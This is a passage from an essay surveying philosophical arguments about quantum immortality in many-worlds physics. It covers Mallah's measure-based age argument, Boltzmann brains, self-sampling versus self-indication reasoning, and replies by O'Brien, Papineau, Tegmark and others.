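O'Brien's statement of the defence does not rely on any claim about extra consciousness. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* distinguishes an objective question, "What should I expect to happen?", from a subjective one, "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" The Born rule answers the objective question, which someone who worries about their family will care about. The subjective question assumes that the person will have a successor. O'Brien compares it to asking what home a couple could give a child if they had one. Their income in futures without a child is irrelevant to that question, and leaving those futures out does not change how likely they are.

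O'Brien also limits Papineau's first premise to value that comes from personal experience. A person who accepts the amended premise can still care about a garden or a grieving friend. When they calculate this kind of value, they leave out the branch in which they die rather than giving their death a value of zero. Papineau's comparison between an outcome with experiences and one without them therefore does not apply to them.

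Carroll and Wallace offer other reasons to count the fatal branch. In *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), Carroll argues that people dislike the prospect of sudden oblivion in itself, and that a branch containing it is just as real as the others. He adds that one future self's gain does not make up for another's loss. Someone who loses a dollar has little reason to celebrate that a version of them in another branch won a million. The comparison is imperfect, since the loser of that bet is alive to regret it, while an instant death leaves nobody to regret it. Carroll's point about oblivion avoids this problem because it concerns what the person wants before the measurement.

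Wallace (2012) admits that he has no decisive argument on this question. He suggests that if people should expect to survive just because they can't experience oblivion, they should expect it in a single world too. O'Brien replies that only many-worlds guarantees a survivor. Carroll cites with approval Derek Parfit's view of identity, on which what matters is that someone continues the person's psychology, and in many-worlds someone always does.

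O'Brien concludes that we can call it irrational to care only about the branches in which one survives only if there are either David Lewis's hidden facts about identity or an objective fact about what people ought to value. A supporter of minimal many-worlds will want neither. O'Brien thinks that without them there is no fact about who is right, and then asks which attitude people could live with.

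To test this, O'Brien imagines a society powered by a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists discover that the reactors should be destroying the world almost constantly, instantly and without warning, although everyone remembers twenty safe years. People cannot stay terrified for decades, and most eventually expect to survive. O'Brien treats this as a sign of what people really care about. But the story follows only the survivors, who make up a vanishingly small part of the original measure. Their calm shows that people get used to a danger that has never visibly harmed them. People deciding whether to switch on the first reactor could know all this and still refuse.

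O'Brien does not discuss Mallah, so applying these arguments to him is an inference, though it seems a sound one. A person can accept Mallah's figures for the bet, including the fall in measure to 1/2, and still prefer the option that scores 12. Because Mallah denies that there is an objective fact about value, he does not have to defend one, but he also cannot show that this person is irrational. He can point out that the preference treats the loser's death as better than the loser going home, and ask whether the person really wants that.

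### Caring about worlds or about experiences

Turchin describes the same disagreement as a difference between two kinds of preference. "World-caring" values depend on how many worlds turn out well, while other values depend only on what the person might feel. In his example, a player has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000 in a lottery and survives only by winning. The lottery is worth $100 when averaged over all ten equally weighted outcomes, but $1,000 when averaged only over those in which the player survives.

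He then makes the player a mother who needs the money for her child's treatment. In nine worlds out of ten, the child ends up with neither the treatment nor a mother. Turchin thinks most of people's evolved values are world-caring, because evolution favours those who leave descendants in the largest share of worlds. This explains why purely self-centred choosers are rare in real life and supports Mallah's claim about what people usually want, although it does not show that everyone wants the same thing.

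Turchin associates world-caring with causal decision theory and caring about experiences with evidential decision theory. This match is doubtful, because the theories differ over whether to choose an act for what it causes or for what it would be evidence of, and a follower of either can care about a world they are no longer in. Turchin argues more convincingly that if everybody played the lottery, the world would soon be empty and the money worthless.

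Someone who cares only about their own experiences also has to consider how good those experiences will be. The idealised device leaves every survivor unharmed, but ordinary dangers can injure survivors, as David Lewis feared. These injuries lower the average quality of survivors' experiences, so even this person has reason to avoid ordinary dangers. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) tries to remove Lewis's fear by treating it as a problem about which future being counts as the same person. It combines Lewis's view that people are extended through time with Robert Nozick's theory that a person continues as the later being that is their closest continuer.

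## What do ordinary ages, or repeated survival, show?

Mallah also uses people's actual ages as evidence of how much experience exists at each age. If a person's measure stayed constant through every danger, people should expect to find themselves extraordinarily old, and they don't. This argument does not depend on what anyone values.

### Guessing the time

Suppose Bob looks at a clock at 12:00, faces the device at 12:30 with a 50% risk, and looks again at 1:00 in the branches where he survives. If measure follows squared amplitude, the 12:00 observations have a measure of 1 and the 1:00 observations a measure of 1/2. Bob has lost track of time and wants to guess what the clock will show before he looks. The effective probability of 12:00 is

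1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3

An ordinary 50% risk of death gives the same answer. If 100 people look at a clock at 12:00 and 50 survive to look at 1:00, then 100 of the 150 observations, or 2/3, happen at 12:00. On the constant-measure assumption, the observations at the two times would have equal measure, and the fraction would be 1/2. The two views therefore make different predictions, but seeing 12:00 would favour Mallah's by only 4 to 3.

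No random process puts Bob at one time or the other. In *Why do Anthropic arguments work?* (2012), Mallah defends guessing by such ratios because this policy makes most of the consciousness involved guess correctly. Suppose that one person sees red and nine see blue if a theory is true, and the numbers are reversed if it is false. Someone who began with even odds and sees red should be 90% confident that the theory is false. If everyone follows this policy, nine people in ten will be right whether or not the theory is true.

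Members of the Everything List call this absolute self-sampling. It means reasoning as if one's present observer-moment (a brief moment of one observer's experience) were drawn from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Mallah avoids the term because it suggests that a draw really takes place.

### From a clock to a lifetime

Mallah applies the argument to age by adding up measure over time, which gives the quantity of observer-moments at each stage of life. The table shows how much of the total falls in the first 80 years under different assumptions.

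| How a person's measure changes | Share of observer-moments in the first 80 years |
|---|---|
| Constant for 80 years, then halves every year for ever | 98.2% |
| Constant for 1,000 years, then zero | 8% |
| Constant for 1 million years, then zero | 0.008% |
| Constant for ever | 0% |

In the first row, the endless tail adds up to only 1.44 years at the original measure, or 1.8% of the total. Someone who is 99% confident in the third row, the million-year life, and 1% confident in the first should lower their confidence in the third to just under 1% on learning that they are under 80. Mallah regards an ordinary age as strong but inconclusive evidence against a very long life of constant measure, and as proof against an endless one.

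The argument counts against constant measure, but it does not rule out extremely old survivors in low-measure branches. Mallah said so in Standish's 2009 thread, where he denied ever having suggested that the tail of old survivors ends. Günther Greindl, another member of the list, replied that Mallah had then conceded quantum immortality. That is true only if immortality means that a survivor exists at every age. Mallah disputes that a person should expect to be that survivor, and the existence of such survivors does not establish that expectation.

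One objection is that even an endless life would include a first 80 years, and anyone who used this argument during them would be wrong. Mallah accepts this but compares it to picking a random number between 0 and 10 and getting exactly π, which is possible but has zero probability. He considers a method with that failure rate more reliable than any theory in physics.

Someone who believes that many-worlds implies immortality could also respond to the evidence of ordinary ages by giving up many-worlds. In a 1999 reply to Finney, Mallah wrote that if many-worlds did imply immortality for the average observer, people's ordinary lifespans would disprove many-worlds. The age argument therefore cannot show by itself that many-worlds and mortality are compatible. To show that, Mallah needs his earlier argument that measure falls when branches end.

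### Brains that form by chance

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that particles form by chance, without evolution. In many-worlds, every arrangement of particles has some slight amplitude even shortly after the Big Bang, so a Boltzmann brain identical to any given person's brain already existed then in some branch of extremely low amplitude. If measure follows squared amplitude, this early copy hardly matters, because evolution later produces the same brain with a far larger amplitude. But if a person's measure can never change once they exist, the early copy fixes it permanently.

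Standish could not see where this argument came from, so Mallah set out the steps in Standish's thread. Before evolution began, a chance brain that resembled a normal person's had about the same measure as any other chance brain. Brains that did not resemble a normal person's vastly outnumbered those that did, so they had far more measure in total. If measure cannot change, they still have far more. A typical observer would then be a chance brain, and we would have no reason to expect the evolved, orderly lives that people actually live.

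A defender could say that a person's measure becomes fixed only at birth, but would then have to explain why an exact copy of the person's brain did not count when it appeared earlier. This is difficult for anyone who thinks a copy in another branch is enough for survival.

Mallah also uses chance brains to argue against the view that the number of copies of a person makes no difference. Chance produces more kinds of observer than evolution does, but far fewer copies of each kind. If only the kinds counted, a typical observer would again be a product of chance.

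### All moments, or only the next ones?

In Standish's thread, Quentin Anciaux objected that these arguments start by assigning an absolute measure to all observer-moments, which he thought made no sense. He preferred relative self-sampling, reasoning as if one's next observer-moment were drawn only from those that continue the present one. He argued that even if Napoleon at 30 had 10³⁰ times the measure of any moment in Anciaux's life, Anciaux's next moment would not be Napoleon's. In his view, the measure of a continuation can be as small as you like, as long as some continuation exists.

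Stathis Papaioannou made the same point with an example. Two computers run identical simulations of a person from 5:00 to 5:01 and then stop. A third computer loads the saved data and continues the simulation until 5:02. Papaioannou said that a person who sees that it is 5:00 can be certain of experiencing the minute after 5:01, even if the first minute had 10¹⁰⁰ times the measure of the second. Mallah answered that a person who had not yet looked at the clock should bet that it is before 5:01, which has a probability of 2/3.

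Both answers can be right, because one is about what comes next and the other is about what time it is now. Relative self-sampling protects quantum immortality from the age argument in the same way. It takes a person's present age as given and predicts only that someone aged 40 will become 41, then 42, and so on without end, not that anyone should already be old.

Relative self-sampling doesn't help someone who has lost track of time, even though some guesses about the time are clearly better than others. Defenders who use absolute self-sampling to guess the time need a reason not to use it for age. Already knowing one's age isn't a sufficient reason, because scientists also know the result of an experiment when they use it to compare theories.

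Mallah objected that the image of a "lucky dip" for one's next moment is misleading, because no consciousness is assigned to one future at random. That is a fair criticism of the image, but absolute self-sampling also reasons as if there were a draw. Mallah justifies his version by the number of correct guesses it produces. Anciaux could reply that he wants to know what he will experience, and that he cannot learn this from the success rate of all observers.

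Standish also replied that quantum immortality predicts a "good innings", after which someone might become senile or be reborn with a different consciousness. It does not predict that people will find themselves much older than everyone else. If immortals lost their memories and started again, most of their observer-moments could seem to belong to an ordinary lifespan, so the age argument would not rule them out. This reply makes quantum immortality harder to test, but it also weakens the claim, because someone reborn without memories may not be the same person in any sense the original cares about.

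### Should we expect to be infants?

Standish also objected that if people should expect to be where measure is greatest, as Mallah's reasoning implies, they should expect to be newborn babies. Some people die at every age, so measure is highest at birth and falls from then on. Papaioannou similarly asked why he was an adult, given that four-year-olds have more measure than thirty-year-olds.

Mallah replied that only deaths reduce a person's total measure, however many versions of them exist by adulthood. If 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, the measure at 30 is 90% of the measure at 4. Someone who knows only that they are either 4 or 30 should put the chance of being 4 at about 53%. The odds are nearly even, so being 30 would not be surprising.

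A stage of life also has more total measure if it lasts longer. Childhood is shorter than adulthood, so a typical observer-moment belongs to an adult. Mallah suggested looking at a cross-section of the population, which contains some children, more adults and almost nobody of extreme age. In the first row of the table above, the first 80 years of life each have the same measure, the highest of any year, but the first year holds only about 1.2% of the total.

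In a book, Standish had called the infant problem a *reductio ad absurdum* of Mallah's argument, but he now accepted that measure might decline too slowly over the first 80 years for the argument to favour infancy. He added that high infant mortality in many countries might not matter if babies are not conscious until their second year. He still rejected absolute self-sampling.

Mallah later gave another reason to leave babies out. In *What to optimize when guessing right for a higher percentage of people* (2016), he proposes counting only observers who might ask the question at issue. His example is mice, which cannot reason about cosmology. The same rule would also exclude newborn babies, who cannot wonder about their expected age.

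### Does gradual death prevent immortality?

Tegmark accepted much of the age argument. In an e-mail that Mallah reproduces, he wrote that if the case for immortality were sound, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet, which would severely discredit many-worlds. He thought the case failed because dying is usually gradual. The device relies on an abrupt change from full awareness to none, whereas an ageing brain loses its cells little by little. Tegmark expected to become less and less self-aware until the end was an anticlimax, like the death of an amoeba.

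Mallah replied that, as with the device, what happens in one branch does not affect the others. Some low-measure branches contain a fully conscious Tegmark whose brain has, by luck, not deteriorated. In Mallah's view, Tegmark is mortal because the measure of those branches keeps decreasing, and the same reasoning applies to sudden deaths.

Tegmark has a better case if people should expect whatever continues their present experience. At each stage of decline, slightly dimmer versions of Tegmark continue his experience and have most of the squared amplitude, so under relative self-sampling he should expect to fade. The device, by contrast, leaves no dimmer version for him to become. But when the faintest awareness finally ends, by the same rule he should expect one of the branches in which it continues. Standish accordingly read Tegmark as describing what quantum immortality might be like,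 although Mallah pointed out that Tegmark had written of a "final death".

### Is survival evidence for many-worlds?

Tegmark thought that someone who survived many runs of the device would have strong evidence for many-worlds. Mallah disagrees, and gives an example in which 200 of 10 billion people face the device once. About 100 of them survive if there is a single world, while if there are many, exactly half of the participants' measure remains, equivalent to 100 people. The effective probability of being a survivor is about 1 in 100 million on both theories, so finding oneself among the survivors doesn't favour either theory. Mallah had made the same point about reaching a great age in his 1999 reply to Finney.

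Mallah makes an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist, survives many runs and then lives for a long time. After ten runs, a single world has a 1/1,024 chance of containing a survivor, while many-worlds certainly contains one, with a measure of 1/1,024. The long life matters because a randomly chosen observer-moment could also come from before the runs. If the time after the runs is as long as the time before, such a moment is about twice as likely to come after them in many-worlds as in a single world. If the time after is a million times as long, the factor is about 1,000. Even this observer has no reason to continue, since another run would halve their measure again.

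Gao (2022), in *Quantum suicide and many worlds*, also concludes that the experiment is no different from ordinary quantum experiments and offers no feasible test of many-worlds. Papineau reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Many-worlds guarantees that someone survives, but the survivor also learns "I am the one who survived", and Papineau thinks that is no more likely under many-worlds than under rival interpretations.

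O'Brien argues in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that Papineau's reasoning would also undermine a popular explanation of fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not exist if the constants of physics were slightly different. If there are many universes with different constants, it is unsurprising that some permit life, and observers can exist only in those. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that the other universes do not explain why *this* universe permits life. Papineau says much the same about why *I* survived. Yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have indicated that they find the many-universes explanation viable.

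One possible difference is that the survivor existed before the experiment, whereas nobody existed before the constants took their values. O'Brien replies that Papineau would still need the kind of hidden fact about identity that David Lewis's account requires. Someone who measures a spin learns something by seeing "up", because they could have found themselves seeing "down". After an instant death, there is no other version the survivor could have been, so without a hidden fact "I am the survivor" means only that the survivor survived. White's objection is controversial, so O'Brien has shown only that rejecting the evidence has a drawback, not that it is a mistake.

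Mallah avoids this problem because he accepts the fine-tuning argument and distinguishes the device from it on other grounds. Lifeless universes contain no observers, so everyone who exists sees a universe that permits life. With the device, there are bystanders and the participants' own earlier lives to count on either theory. This distinction requires no hidden facts about identity, but it does assume absolute self-sampling. Anyone who adopts relative self-sampling to escape the age argument cannot draw this distinction, and should count survival as evidence for many-worlds.

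*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter, 2026) applies a fine-tuning-style argument to the origin of life. If life is rare enough, its existence is surprising if there is only one history, but almost certain somewhere if there are many. Many-worlds posits many histories for reasons unrelated to the origin of life. Baxter cites the lack of any sign of alien life as a reason to doubt that life is common. The argument starts from the fact that life exists somewhere, so it faces White's objection that this leaves out the more specific fact that life exists here.

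### When theories disagree about the number of observers

Mallah now says that some of the 2009 paper is dated and that he intends to update its section on anthropic probability, the kind of reasoning that treats one's own existence and situation as evidence. The change concerns how to compare theories that predict different numbers of observers. *What to optimize when guessing right for a higher percentage of people* discusses a test that is right 99% of the time, in a case where there are 100 observers if a theory is true and 9,900 if it is false. In either case, 99 observers see the result that favours the theory (99% of 100, or 1% of 9,900).

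Suppose an observer who began with even odds sees that result. Under the self-sampling assumption, the observer compares the *share* of observers who see it on each theory, and becomes 99% confident that the theory is true. Under the self-indication assumption, the observer compares the *number* who see it, and the odds stay even. The first rule produces the highest average percentage of correct guesses, and the second produces the highest average number of correct guesses.

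The age argument depends on comparing the share of observer-moments that fall at ordinary ages, rather than their number. A million-year life of constant measure contains as many observer-moments before the age of 80 as an ordinary life does, plus a huge number of later ones. If we compare numbers, then, being at an ordinary age is no evidence against such a long life. Mallah had argued against a proposal by Weissman, in which worlds keep multiplying, on the ground that most observers would then live in the far future. In a February 2016 note on his blog, he acknowledged that this objection similarly fails if theories gain credibility in proportion to their number of observers.

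Counting by number would also remove the exception for a lone observer, because the expected amount of life after ten runs is the same in a single world as in many. The clock example is safer because the two rules agree within a single theory, as Mallah had noted in *Why do Anthropic arguments work?*. Anyone who accepts that Bob's measure halves should therefore still give 12:00 a probability of 2/3.

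Mallah does not think counting by number is the right way to compare versions of many-worlds. It would make some form of many-worlds almost certain before anyone did an experiment, just because many worlds contain more observers. It would also turn a small suspicion that chance brains vastly outnumber normal ones into near-certainty that we are chance brains. But he finds problems with shares too. Under that rule, the first human, deciding whether to have children, would conclude that a large line of descendants was improbable because it would make being the first so unusual. In 2016 he concluded that both rules can lead to bad policies and that the best compromise depends on a person's preferences. The 2009 paper called the age argument a "proof", but on his later view its force depends partly on which kind of success a person wants their guesses to have.
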